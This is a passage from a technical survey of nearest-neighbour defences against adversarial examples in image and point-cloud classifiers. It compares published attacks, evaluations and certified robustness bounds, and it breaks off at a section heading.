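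This conclusion is hard to accept because the adaptive attack was weaker than iterative FGSM, which ignores the neighbours. On SVHN, iterative FGSM left DkNN wrong on 82% of images with half the budget. On MNIST, it left DkNN wrong on 83% at an ε of 0.25, while the adaptive attack managed 19.6% at 0.3. Matching one guide at one layer is evidently a poor way to change a vote over all layers. The budgets were also large. An ε of 0.1 allows every value to change by 25 of the 255 brightness steps, so people would be expected to see the difference, but that doesn't show whether a better attack could succeed with a smaller budget. Other researchers later built such attacks.

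### Searching billions of web images

DkNN needs a label for every example in its database. Dubey and colleagues removed this requirement by having a network classify the stored images in advance, so the database can contain any pictures from the web. The defence then looks up those predictions.

To represent an image, they take the output of a late layer of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. This output has 2,048 channels at each of 7 × 7 positions. They average each channel over the positions, then reduce the resulting 2,048 numbers to 256 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. At four bytes per number, the features for a billion images take up about a terabyte. For their largest database, of 50 billion images, they use a different pooling method and store the features with fewer bits.

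The search returns the K = 50 images with the smallest Euclidean distance to the input's features. Accuracy rose with K and levelled off at about 50. Each neighbour comes with a vector s of predicted probabilities for the C classes, and the defence chooses the class with the largest weighted average. Dubey and colleagues tried three weights:

- uniform: w = 1/K
- entropy-based: w = |log C + Σ_c s_c log s_c|
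- diversity-based: w = Σ (ŝ₁ − ŝ_m)^P, summed over m = 2, …, M + 1

In the last formula, ŝ is s sorted from largest to smallest, with M = 20 and P = 3. The second and third formulas give less weight to neighbours that the network cannot classify confidently. Such neighbours are common in a web database because many pictures show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

For example, suppose the network gives one neighbour's top class a probability of 0.9 and another's 0.3, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 classes. The entropy-based weights are 5.9 and 1.5, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The diversity-based weights are 14.6 and 0.54, a ratio of 27 to 1, so cubing the gap between class probabilities leaves the uncertain neighbour with little influence.

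The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent with diversity-based weights, which did best on the two largest databases. The attack is PGD with ten steps and a normalised l2 distance of 0.06. The grey-box attacker generates adversarial examples using the defender's own ResNet-50, and the black-box attacker uses a smaller network, ResNet-18. Neither attacker knows about the defence.

| Database | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box |
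|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain ResNet-50) | 76.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 50 billion random social-media images | 67.6 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| 1 billion social-media images with relevant hashtags | 68.1 | 46.2 | 58.7 |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1 | 28.6 | 31.2 |

With the billion-image database, the defence lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and raises accuracy under attack from about 4% to between 46% and 59%. The ImageNet training set works much worse and lowers clean accuracy by 29 points. With the billion-image database, uniform weights reduce accuracy in the grey-box test from 46.2% to 41.5%. The choice of weights makes no difference with the ImageNet training images, probably because the network was trained on them and classifies nearly all of them with high confidence.

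The plain network does about equally badly in both tests, so the 12.5-point gap between them with the billion-image database must come from the search. The search features also come from a ResNet-50, and an attack on that architecture probably disturbs them more than an attack on ResNet-18 does. Dubey and colleagues suggest making the feature network less similar to the classifier.

These scores may overstate the attacker's success because many of the errors confuse similar classes, such as golden retriever and labrador. Such errors barely help someone who wants an objectionable picture to pass as harmless. Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem on ImageNet by requiring the attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

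### What a distance of 0.06 means per pixel

The figure of about 8 brightness steps for a normalised distance of 0.06 assumes an image of medium brightness, and a darker image allows a smaller change. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses the same measure and shows a photograph for which an iterative FGSM setting of 0.03 corresponds to a distance of 0.075. If every value in that photograph changed by 0.03, its typical value was 0.4, so a distance of 0.06 would allow a typical change of 0.024, or about 6 steps.

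A typical change of 6 to 8 steps exceeds the usual l-infinity budget of 4 steps on ImageNet, although the two norms limit the attacker differently.

### Database size and the choice of layer

Dubey and colleagues found that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points each time the database doubles in size, at every attack strength they tried:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₂(number of images)

The value of b appears only as the slope of a curve, but the table above allows a rough estimate. Going from 1.3 million to 1 billion images takes 9.6 doublings and adds 17.6 points in the grey-box test and 27.5 in the black-box test, or about 2 to 3 points per doubling. The two databases contain different kinds of pictures, so size may not account for all of this gain. The rule also means that each further gain of the same size requires twice as much storage as the one before.

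Images with hashtags that match ImageNet's classes also gave results 1 to 4 points higher than the same number of random images. This advantage and the heavier compression of the features may together explain why 50 billion random images did worse than 1 billion selected ones.

Dubey and colleagues also compared features from four depths of the network. Late layers gave higher accuracy overall, but accuracy fell less with early layers as the attack grew stronger. A small perturbation has had little chance to grow by the time it reaches an early layer. However, early features respond to differences unrelated to the subject of the picture, so the neighbours are less relevant. Papernot and McDaniel saw the same stability in early layers, whose neighbours often still had the right label under attack. DkNN uses all the layers at once, and Dubey and colleagues leave combining depths in this way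 to future work.

### Attacks that know about the search

Dubey and colleagues designed two attacks on their own defence. In both, the attacker imitates the defender by searching an attack database for the image's 50 nearest neighbours.

The first attack, PGD-PR, works on predictions. It follows the usual gradient for the image and adds, with a weight of 0.05, the gradients that would raise the network's loss on the 50 neighbours. The second, PGD-FS, works on the features g that the search uses. Its aim is to increase the total distance between the image and its neighbours:

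maximise Σ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖² over the 50 neighbours x′

Once the image's features have moved far enough away, the defender's search should return other neighbours.

The defence provides only limited robustness when the attacker has the classifier, the feature network and the same billion-image database, and Dubey and colleagues state that it breaks in this setting. The attacks that broke it were not especially strong, and ran for ten steps. PGD-PR kept the neighbours it found at the start, and PGD-FS pushed the image away from its current neighbours without steering it towards those of any wrong class.

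Dubey and colleagues then tested attackers with only partial access to the defender's database of 500 million images. In one test, they gave the attacker random subsets of different sizes, and PGD-FS did more damage as the subset grew. In another, they gave the attacker 500 million images and varied how many were also in the defender's database. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew, but the defence remained effective when the overlap was small.

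### Is a secret database a defence?

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the defence can work against an informed attacker as long as the database stays secret. They accept that this is security by obfuscation and fails if the secret gets out. They argue that in practice few attackers could assemble the same hundreds of millions of images, and that the defender can choose the images at random.

Cryptographers also rely on secrets, but they confine the secret to a key and assume that the enemy knows everything else. A database makes a poor key because an attacker with part of it already does more damage than one with none, whereas a guess that gets most of a cryptographic key right is normally useless. A billion images are also harder to replace than a leaked key. The images were public posts on a social-media site, so an attacker who collected posts with the same hashtags would probably get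 some of them.

It is also doubtful that the attacker needs the same pictures. The gradient of the PGD-FS objective with respect to the image x depends on the neighbours only through the average of their features. Two random samples of 500 million images from one source should contain similar pictures and produce similar averages, so overlap should matter little. However, the update rules in Dubey and colleagues' paper differentiate with respect to the neighbours x′. If this is not a misprint, each step depended on the particular neighbours the attacker had found. That would make the attack weaker than it could be, and might explain why overlap mattered so much.

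A more direct attack, which the tests of Zhao and Cho's network left out, would steer the image's features towards a wrong class. The attacker would not need a copy of the database, because they could compute the average features of that class from the public ImageNet training set. The image's nearest neighbours in any large collection of natural images should then be mostly pictures of the wrong class. Dubey and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so their experiments show that keeping the database secret hampers PGD-FS, but not that it would stop a better attack.

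### Image quilting replaces patches by their neighbours

Image quilting applies the nearest-neighbour idea to small pieces of a picture. Guo and colleagues cut a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from random places in the ImageNet training images and use them to rebuild each input. For each position on a grid, the method finds the ten stored patches closest in pixel values to the input's patch and picks one at random. Neighbouring patches overlap, and the method joins them along the line where the seam is least visible. The classifier then receives a picture that contains none of the attacker's pixels. Guo and colleagues consider it unlikely that clean patches contain the structures found in adversarial perturbations.

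The rebuilt picture looks coarse, and a network trained on normal photographs classifies it poorly. Dubey and colleagues measured 41.4% accuracy on clean images for such a network. Wiyatno and colleagues list lost clean accuracy as the method's main drawback. Guo and colleagues recovered most of the loss by training a ResNet-50 on quilted images, which brought clean accuracy to about 70%.

Both tests of the retrained network used adversarial images at a normalised distance of 0.06. In the first, the images were generated against an ordinary ResNet-50, and accuracy stayed between 64% and 66% under FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and CW. In the second, the attacker had the retrained network and lacked only the quilting step, and accuracy was between 31% and 40%. About half of the robust accuracy in the first test therefore depended on the attacker not having the network's weights.

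Guo and colleagues expected quilting to work even against attackers who knew about it, because choosing a patch is not differentiable and the random choice means an attack has to work on many possible images at once. They considered adversarial training at a disadvantage because it produces a differentiable network.

Athalye and colleagues reduced this defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. Because a quilted image resembles the original, BPDA can substitute the identity function for quilting when it computes the gradient. Averaging the gradient over random draws accounts for the random choice among ten patches. Their l2 budget of 0.005 is on a different scale from Guo and colleagues' 0.06.

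A year later, quilting still had the highest black-box score in Dubey and colleagues' comparison, 61.8%, because their attacker did not know it was being used. The identity function is a less natural substitute for a defence that replaces the whole picture, since the neighbours may look different from the input. In that case the attacker can target the features used for the search instead, as PGD-FS does.

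### Point clouds: a recent use

*KNN-Defense* (Jamali, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues, 2025) applies Dubey and colleagues' method to point clouds. A point cloud is an unordered set of points on the surface of an object, like the output of a car's laser scanner. An attacker can shift points, add points or remove the ones that most affect the classifier's output.

Earlier defences repair the point cloud before classifying it, by deleting outlying points, filling in gaps or, as IF-Defense does, reconstructing the object's surface. Jamali and colleagues argue that such repairs are poorly suited to attacks that remove points. Their method leaves the cloud unchanged and replaces the classifier's decision. It takes the input's features from inside the network, finds the 5 to 15 training objects with the closest features, and averages the network's predictions for them, using the same three weighting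 schemes as Dubey and colleagues.

Most of their tests use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 classes, with 1,024 points per object. The table gives accuracy in per cent with uniform weights on four networks. The attack removes 200 points, and IF-Defense was the best rival defence against it on every network.

| Network | Clean, no defence | Clean, KNN-Defense | Attack, no defence | Attack, IF-Defense | Attack, KNN-Defense |
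|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.1 | 83.6 | 27.1 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| PointNet++ | 89.2 | 87.0 | 62.7 | 68.5 | 72.1 |
| DGCNN | 91.9 | 89.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 77.4 |
| PCT | 92.4 | 90.5 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 83.2 |

KNN-Defense's gain over IF-Defense is 20 percentage points on PointNet and between 3 and 8 on the other classifiers. The results are mixed against attacks that shift points. On PointNet++, accuracy under one such attack was 63.7% with KNN-Defense and 89.2% with IF-Defense. Some scores under targeted attacks are higher than the clean accuracy, for example 90.7% compared with 83.6% on PointNet, because Jamali and colleagues ran those attacks only on objects from the ten largest classes but measured clean accuracy on all 40.

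The method is also fast, taking 5.4 milliseconds per object compared with 31 for IF-Defense. It does less well on ScanObjectNN, a set of scans of real objects. With PCT, clean accuracy falls from 76.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy under the attack that removes 200 points rises from 53.3% to 63.0%. Jamali and colleagues attribute the weaker results to features that separate the classes less clearly.

All the attacks target the plain classifiers rather than the neighbour search. The ModelNet40 database is a public training set of 9,843 objects, so an attacker could reproduce the search exactly. Dubey and colleagues had already found that their version of the defence breaks when the attacker has the same database.

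## Do nearest-neighbour defences hold when the attacker knows how they work?

Measuring how hard a neighbour search is to fool requires an attacker who takes the search into account and looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the search's outcome. Researchers who study such attacks often report a mean perturbation norm instead of a robust accuracy. For each test image, they find the shortest perturbation they can that makes the classifier wrong, then average the l2 lengths. A larger mean suggests a more robust classifier. MNIST images have 28 × 28 pixels, so dividing the norm by 28 gives the typical change per pixel, which for a norm of 2.8 is a tenth of the brightness range.

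This measure favours the defender. No attack can find a perturbation shorter than the shortest one that exists, so a poor attack makes any classifier look more robust than it is. Measuring the size of this error requires computing the true minimum, which is possible for nearest-neighbour classifiers when k = 1.

### The exact attack on a single neighbour

When k = 1, each stored example x_j fixes the label of all the points that are closer to it than to any other stored example. These points form its Voronoi cell. The cells have flat sides and together fill the whole space. The smallest adversarial perturbation therefore moves the input to the nearest point of any cell with a wrong label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, find that point by solving one optimisation problem for each such cell and keeping the shortest answer. Wang, Liu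 and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, write the problem for one wrong-class example x_j as follows:

minimise ‖δ‖² subject to ‖x + δ − x_j‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − x_i‖² for every x_i of the right class

Expanding the squares produces the term ‖x + δ‖² on both sides. It cancels, and each constraint becomes linear in δ:

δ · (x_j − x_i) ≥ (‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖²) / 2

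Minimising a squared length under linear constraints is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time. Finding the smallest perturbation for an ordinary ReLU network is NP-hard, so a single-neighbour classifier is much easier to evaluate in this respect.

Wang and colleagues showed that a simpler method, suggested for k = 1 in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, can find a perturbation arbitrarily longer than the shortest one. The method moves the input in a straight line towards each wrong-class example and keeps the shortest move that changes the label. Suppose the input is at (0,0), a right-class example is at (4,0) and a wrong-class example is at (4,2). The boundary between the two cells is the horizontal line at height 1, so the shortest perturbation goes straight up and has length 1. A move towards the wrong-class example crosses the boundary at (2,1), after a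 distance of 2.24. If the examples are instead at (10,0) and (10,2), this distance grows to 5.1 while the true minimum is still 1.

The error is smaller on real images but still matters. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues measured a true mean of 1.491. Moving towards one nearby wrong-class example gave 1.851, and trying ten of them gave 1.755.

MNIST has about 54,000 wrong-class cells for each test image, but most of them can be ruled out cheaply. To enter the cell of x_j, the input must at least cross the plane halfway between x_j and any right-class example x_i. The distance to that plane is

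(‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖²) / (2‖x_j − x_i‖)

In the example above, this distance is (20 − 16)/(2 × 2) = 1. If it exceeds the length of the best perturbation found so far, the attack can skip the cell. Wang and colleagues take the nearest examples first and solve only 2.5 quadratic programs per image on average. They processed 100 MNIST images in about three minutes.

The exact attack also shows that nearest neighbours have some robustness on simple images. At an l-infinity budget of 0.1 on MNIST, a single-neighbour classifier on raw pixels was wrong on 27% of images, while a small convolutional network under attack was wrong on 82%. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the error rates were 78% for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 82% for the network, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was wrong on 23% of unaltered images. Wang and colleagues did not compare the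 nearest-neighbour classifier with an adversarially trained network, and they expect its error on unaltered images to be too high on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### More neighbours, many more cells

For larger k, the label depends on which k examples are nearest, so the space divides into one region for each possible set of k neighbours. According to Yang and colleagues, n stored examples produce up to "n choose k" regions, each with up to k(n − k) constraints. With 2,000 stored images, there are 2,000 regions for k = 1, up to 1.3 billion for k = 3 and up to 265 trillion for k = 5. Each program is still easy to solve, but there are far too many to solve them all.

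Yang and colleagues therefore also proposed an approximate attack, which examines only the regions containing the nearest wrong-class training examples. In 2021 Sitawarin and colleagues proposed a search through the same regions, which together form a higher-order Voronoi diagram. The search starts from the region containing the input and expands outwards until it reaches a region with a different label. It also needs approximations for large k.

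These approximations leave a lot of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues used a greedy choice of neighbours to attack a classifier that separates the digits 0 and 8. The mean perturbation norm rose from 2.49 for one neighbour to 3.79 for nine, while a lower bound computed without any attack fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.18. The true mean for nine neighbours lies between 2.18 and 3.79, so the experiment does not show whether the extra neighbours made the classifier more robust or only made the attack less efficient.

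Region searches also fail when a neural network computes the features. The regions have flat sides in feature space, but the attacker changes pixels, and in pixel space those sides become complicated curved surfaces. Attacks on defences that combine neighbours with a network need gradients.

### A smooth loss instead of a hard vote

The attack in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* chooses m training images as guides and moves the input relative to them:

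minimise Σ w_i · σ(‖x_i − (x + δ)‖ − η)

The weight w_i is 1 for a guide from a wrong class and −1 for one from the right class. The threshold η stands for the distance to the kth neighbour. In a real vote, an example counts fully within that distance and not at all beyond it. The sigmoid σ approximates this with a smooth step from 0 to 1 around the threshold. If all the guides come from the wrong class, the sum is roughly the number of guides still beyond the threshold, and gradient descent can reduce it. In DkNN, neighbours vote at every layer, so the attacker adds up this sum over the layers, with a separate threshold for each.

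This first version saves computation by picking the guides only once, all from one wrong class, and by setting η to the average distance between a training image and its kth neighbour instead of measuring that distance for the image under attack.

The new attack was nevertheless much stronger than the adaptive attack that Papernot and McDaniel had tried on their own defence. At an l-infinity budget of 0.2 on MNIST, DkNN's accuracy was 88.9% under their attack and 17.4% under the new one. At 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero, whereas Papernot and McDaniel had reported an attack success rate of only 19.6%. Without a fixed budget, the l2 version fooled DkNN on every image, with a mean perturbation norm of 2.16.

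One illustrated case suggests why the designers' attack did so badly. After a successful attack turned a six into a five, nearly all the neighbours at the last layer were fives, but those at the first layer were still mostly sixes. The designers' attack tried to match a wrong-class image at the first layer, where the neighbours seem hardest to change, but an attacker only needs enough wrong votes across all layers combined.

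### Training a network to imitate the vote

*AdvKnn* obtains gradients by attaching a single fully connected layer to one layer of the classifier and training it to predict the share of neighbours in each class. If 60% of an image's neighbours are cats and 40% are dogs, the target is that split rather than just the label "cat". An attacker can then run FGSM or its iterative version through the added layer. Like BPDA, this method uses a differentiable substitute for the operation that has no gradient, but the attacker learns the substitute from data. The adversarial soft kNN loss, which other researchers also use for training, is a later substitute.

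At the budgets Papernot and McDaniel had used, this reduced DkNN's accuracy under iterative FGSM from 16.8% to 6.0% on MNIST and from 17.9% to 10.2% on SVHN. Under single-step FGSM, accuracy on MNIST fell from 54.9% to 28.1%. The higher figures come from attacks on the plain network, so much of DkNN's robustness in that test depended on the attacker ignoring the vote. The substitute doesn't always help the attacker, since iterative FGSM against a single-layer kNN on Fashion-MNIST left 5.8% accuracy without it and 7.5% with it.

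### What the 2020 attack changed

Sitawarin and Wagner revised the smooth-loss attack in 2020. The new loss replaces the sigmoid with a function that is zero up to a point and then rises steadily:

minimise Σ max{ w_i · (‖x_i − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0 } + c‖δ‖²

A sigmoid is almost flat far from its threshold. With the steepness used in 2019, its slope for a guide 5 units beyond the threshold is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so that guide has practically no effect on the gradient. This mattered less for DkNN because its cosine distances stay within a narrow range, but Euclidean distances between images can be large. In the new loss, a distant wrong-class guide still pulls the input towards it. Once the guide is inside the threshold, its term becomes zero and the last term can shorten the perturbation. The constant Δ, about 10⁻⁵, prevents ties by placing the input slightly on the wrong side.

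The attack now recomputes the threshold and the guides as the image moves, every 20 steps in the tests on plain kNN. An outdated threshold can make the defence look better than it is in two ways. Suppose the kth neighbour of the original image is 2 units away. If the attack moves the image into a sparser area, where the kth neighbour is 3 units away, the old threshold makes the attack move the image closer to its guides than the vote requires, so the perturbation is larger than necessary. If the new area is denser and the kth neighbour is 1.5 units away, guides at a distance of 2 get no vote and the attack fails.

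Half of the guides now come from the right class, with a weight of −1. To win a vote, an attacker can bring wrong-class examples inside the threshold or push right-class examples out of it. The 2019 version took guides only from the wrong class, so it did not use the second option, even when pushing away a few neighbours would have been easier.

Sitawarin and Wagner also run the attack from several starting points. They use the original image first, then each of the nearest training images that the classifier assigns to another class (three in the tests on plain kNN). A search that starts from the original image can get stuck in a local minimum without finding an adversarial example. A training image of another class is already on the wrong side of the boundary, so the attack only has to move back towards the original while staying on that side. Failures matter when computing the mean norm,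 because an image on which the attack fails has no perturbation length to include in the average. The attack also saves the shortest successful perturbation it finds along the way, whereas the 2019 version checked for success only three times, near the end of its 400 steps.

Sitawarin and Wagner tested how much these changes improved the measurement by running the attacks on a plain kNN classifier for MNIST threes and fives, with 1,000 training images of each digit. The table gives the mean l2 norm, with the approximate running time in brackets.

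| Attack | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact region search | 2.475 (30 hours) | – | – |
| Approximate region search | 2.475 (2 hours) | 2.986 (11 hours) | 3.247 (44 hours) |
| 2019 gradient attack | 3.434 (1 minute) | 3.913 (1 minute) | 3.976 (1 minute) |
| 2020 gradient attack | 2.748 (5 minutes) | 2.967 (5 minutes) | 3.091 (5 minutes) |

For k = 1, the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation is known exactly. The 2019 attack overstated it by 39% and the 2020 attack by 11%. For larger k, the 2020 attack found shorter perturbations than the other attacks, but its remaining error is unknown. The 30-hour figure for the exact search comes from one implementation. Wang and colleagues' faster solver handled 100 images in minutes with the full MNIST training set, although on different hardware.

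### No defence beat adversarial training

Sitawarin and Wagner then attacked three defences that combine neighbours with a network. DkNN used 75 neighbours at each of four layers. The single-layer version used five neighbours at the last convolutional layer. The tested version of Dubey and colleagues' method reduced the features to 64 numbers, searched for 50 neighbours in the MNIST training set and took an unweighted average of the network's outputs for them. Sitawarin and Wagner tried each defence with features from an ordinary network and from an adversarially trained one. The attacker had the training set, all the weights and the search settings.

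All the results in the table are for MNIST. Each norm is an average over 100 test images that the model classified correctly. The attack on the two networks without neighbours is CW. If an attack failed on some images, its success rate is shown in brackets.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | CW | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78 | 1.397 | – | – |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47 | 2.826 | – | – |
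| kNN on pixels, k = 5 | 96.71 | – | 3.319 (97%) | 2.187 |
| DkNN, ordinary features | 98.77 | – | 1.993 | 1.754 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained features | 97.73 | – | 2.679 | 2.463 |
| Single-layer kNN, ordinary features | 99.10 | – | 2.096 (94%) | 1.518 |
| Single-layer kNN, adversarially trained features | 98.71 | – | 2.935 (97%) | 2.299 |
| Dubey and colleagues, ordinary features | 98.38 | – | 2.006 | 1.261 |
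| Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained features | 96.80 | – | 2.699 | 2.398 |

None of the defences was more robust than the adversarially trained network on its own. The 2019 attack would have led to a different conclusion, because under it kNN on pixels and the single-layer defence with adversarially trained features both had perturbation norms above the network's 2.826. The 2020 attack reduced those norms by 34% and 22%, respectively.

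With ordinary features, DkNN and the single-layer version were somewhat more robust than the ordinary network. Dubey and colleagues' method, at 1.261, was less robust than the undefended network. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels was more robust than all three, but its clean accuracy was about two percentage points lower.

Adding a neighbour search to an adversarially trained network lowered the mean norm by 0.36 to 0.53 and raised clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The single-layer version had the largest accuracy gain, with clean error falling from 3.5% to 1.3%. A defender who cares mostly about ordinary inputs might accept that trade-off, but adversarial training provides most of the robustness.

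The comparison uses different attacks on models with and without neighbours. This probably favours the neighbour defences, because CW can use exact gradients while the kNN attack has to approximate the vote. In the one case where the true minimum perturbation was known, the kNN attack overestimated it by 11%. A better attack on the adversarially trained network could still narrow the gap, however.

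Sitawarin and Wagner's evaluation is also narrow. It uses only l2 perturbations and a small sample of 100 images from MNIST, the easiest of the usual image benchmarks. The result for Dubey and colleagues' method is therefore weak evidence about how it performs in its original setting, with a billion web images and ImageNet photographs. Sitawarin and Wagner chose the layer, the number of neighbours and other settings carefully, but they did not test on ImageNet and do not conclude that the method must fail there.

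### Does credibility expose the attack?

Even when an attack changes the label, a defender could still reject inputs to which DkNN gives low credibility. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* tests this on MNIST with a credibility threshold of 0.1, using an attack that was not designed to raise credibility. Rejecting inputs below the threshold reduced clean accuracy to 91.2%, and 28% of successful adversarial examples still passed at a budget of 0.2, rising to 43% at a budget of 0.3.

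Sitawarin and Wagner made that attempt by accepting a perturbed image only when a large majority of its neighbours belonged to the wrong class. To reach a credibility of at least 0.275, the attack needed a mean perturbation norm of 3.39, almost twice the 1.75 needed to change the label alone. For the maximum credibility of 1, it needed 4.03. People can see changes of this size, and the altered digits start to look like the wrong class. On this evidence, requiring high credibility makes attacks harder on MNIST.

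A better attack might need a smaller perturbation. The experiments in *AdvKnn* produced an average credibility of 0.46 at a mean norm of about 3.0. The two results are not directly comparable, because one is an average and the other is a minimum for every image, but the *AdvKnn* result suggests that 3.39 is too high an estimate. Raising the threshold also means rejecting more ordinary images. In the same experiments, a threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of the adversarial examples but rejected 48% of the ordinary images.

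### How one robustness claim fell apart

The single-layer defence had much better results when it was first proposed. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, replaced the last layer of a network with a vote among 75 neighbours and looked for features that small input changes would hardly affect. They tried networks trained in several ways, including an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels.

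Sitawarin and Wagner measured sensitivity by how much a network can stretch a tiny change to its input. The largest stretch averaged 26 for an ordinary network, 1.8 for an adversarially trained one and 1.5 for the autoencoder. This fits the later finding that ordinary features make a weak basis for a neighbour search. But the stretch is a flawed measure of robustness, because multiplying all the features by ten would increase it tenfold without changing any neighbours. They treated it only as a sanity check.

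On MNIST, neighbours in the autoencoder's feature space gave a mean norm of 3.07, with a clean accuracy of 95.1%. The best comparable figure from earlier work was 2.3. On CIFAR-10, adding the neighbour vote to an adversarially trained network raised the mean norm from 1.24 to 2.30, while clean accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%. The typical change per colour value rose from about 6 to about 11 of the 255 brightness steps. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that the defence surpassed the state of the art on both datasets.

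The CIFAR-10 result was already puzzling, because the same neighbour vote *reduced* the mean norm for an ordinary network from 0.21 to 0.14. The comparison also used CW to attack the networks without neighbours, but a slightly modified form of the 2019 gradient attack for those with them. If the second attack was weaker, the vote would appear to help even if it did nothing.

Sitawarin and Wagner checked for this problem. They wrote that their attack probably missed the smallest perturbations, so they also ran Boundary, an attack that uses only the model's decisions, on 100 MNIST images. For a network trained on l-infinity perturbations, Boundary found perturbations with a mean norm of about 2.0, far below what the gradient attack had found, and they attributed the difference to gradient masking. For the autoencoder, the gradient attack did better than Boundary, so the autoencoder's high score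 seemed reliable. But agreement between two attacks is weak evidence if both miss the smallest perturbations, and Boundary did not always succeed.

The stronger attack reversed the comparison on MNIST. In 2019, adding the neighbour vote to an adversarially trained network appeared to raise the mean norm from 2.91 to 3.04. In the 2020 table, a similar defence with five neighbours scores 2.299, compared with 2.826 for the adversarially trained network alone. The old attack still gives 2.935 for the five-neighbour defence, so the drop from 3.04 comes mainly from the stronger attack, not from using fewer neighbours.

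The two researchers later marked their published code as deprecated because "the empirical results reported are INACCURATE". They explained that their stronger attack had found smaller perturbations, and that the defence offered no significant improvement over adversarial training, except possibly in clean accuracy. The 2020 experiments included neither the autoencoder nor CIFAR-10, so they do not correct the 3.07 and 2.30 figures. The 2019 paper's certified bound for a single-neighbour version comes from a proof, so it does not depend on how well an attack searches.

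## What can be proved about nearest neighbours and projection?

A proof of robustness covers every perturbation up to a stated length, including those that no attack has tried. For a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the proof takes a few lines and uses only distances.

### The guarantee for one neighbour

Suppose an input x lies at distance a from the nearest stored example of its own class and at distance b from the nearest example of any other class, with a smaller than b. An attacker adds a perturbation δ. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the own-class example is now at most a + ‖δ‖, and the distance to every other-class example is at least b − ‖δ‖. The nearest example therefore has the right label as long as

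a + ‖δ‖ < b − ‖δ‖, which means ‖δ‖ < (b − a)/2

If a = 2 and b = 5, no perturbation shorter than 1.5 changes the label. The defender can compute this bound without the true label by using the predicted label instead. The bound is then a distance within which the prediction cannot change, whether or not it is correct.

The bound allows for the worst possible arrangement of the stored examples, so it is often too conservative. With only two stored examples, the label changes at the plane halfway between them. The distance to that plane is (b² − a²)/(2D), where D is the distance between the examples. The exact attack uses this distance to rule out cells. The table shows three arrangements with a = 2 and b = 5.

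| D | Arrangement | Guarantee | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Input on the line between the two examples | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5.4 | The examples lie at right angles as seen from the input | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| 3 | Own-class example between the input and the other example | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The exact distance equals the guarantee multiplied by (a + b)/D. Since D cannot exceed a + b, the guarantee never exceeds the exact distance, and the two are equal when the input lies directly between the two examples. With many stored examples, finding the exact distance requires the Voronoi-cell attack, whereas computing the guarantee requires only two distances.

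The proof holds for any norm, but the classifier's distance and the attacker's budget must use the same one. On MNIST, changing all 784 pixels by ε gives a perturbation of l2 length 28ε, so an l2 guarantee of 1.5 covers an l-infinity budget of only about 0.054.

A similar guarantee holds for larger k. With two classes and k = 3, an input keeps its label if its second-nearest own-class example is closer than its second-nearest other-class example. The guaranteed radius is again half the difference between the two distances. Both distances grow with k, so the radius can rise or fall.

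### From pixels to features

When a defence compares features, the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the network φ can stretch a change in the pixels. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs

A pixel change δ then moves the features by at most L‖δ‖. With a and b measured in feature space, the label is safe if

‖δ‖ < (b − a)/(2L)

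For a deep network, the resulting guarantee in pixel space is usually tiny. The simplest upper bound on L is the product of each layer's largest stretch. If ten layers can each double a distance, the product is 1,024, and a feature-space guarantee of 1.5 shrinks to about 0.0015 in pixel space. The true L may be much smaller, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, but it is hard to compute. It is also at least as large as any observed stretch. Sitawarin and Wagner's average of 26 for an ordinary MNIST network would already reduce 1.5 to 0.058.

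The guarantee depends only on the ratio of b − a to L, which limits how much a feature extractor can improve it. Let x′ be the nearest other-class example in pixel space. Its features are at most L‖x − x′‖ from those of x, so b cannot exceed that distance, and the guarantee cannot exceed ‖x − x′‖/2. In the example with pixel distances of 2 and 5, raw pixels give a guarantee of 1.5, and no feature extractor could raise it above 2.5. An ideal extractor would reach 2.5 by mapping the input and its own-class neighbour to the same point without bringing the other class any closer.

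*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) avoids the problem of a large L by using networks whose L is at most 1. The guarantee is easy to compute for these networks, and the share of test inputs it covers is a conservative estimate of robust accuracy.

The training data limit how small L can be. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a network that fits two very close training examples of different classes must change steeply between them. If the examples are 0.1 apart and the network's outputs for them differ by 1, L is at least 10. But a classifier with a large L is not necessarily fragile. A classifier that switches abruptly halfway between two examples has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet each example must move half the distance to the other before its label changes.

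### How many neighbours does robustness need?

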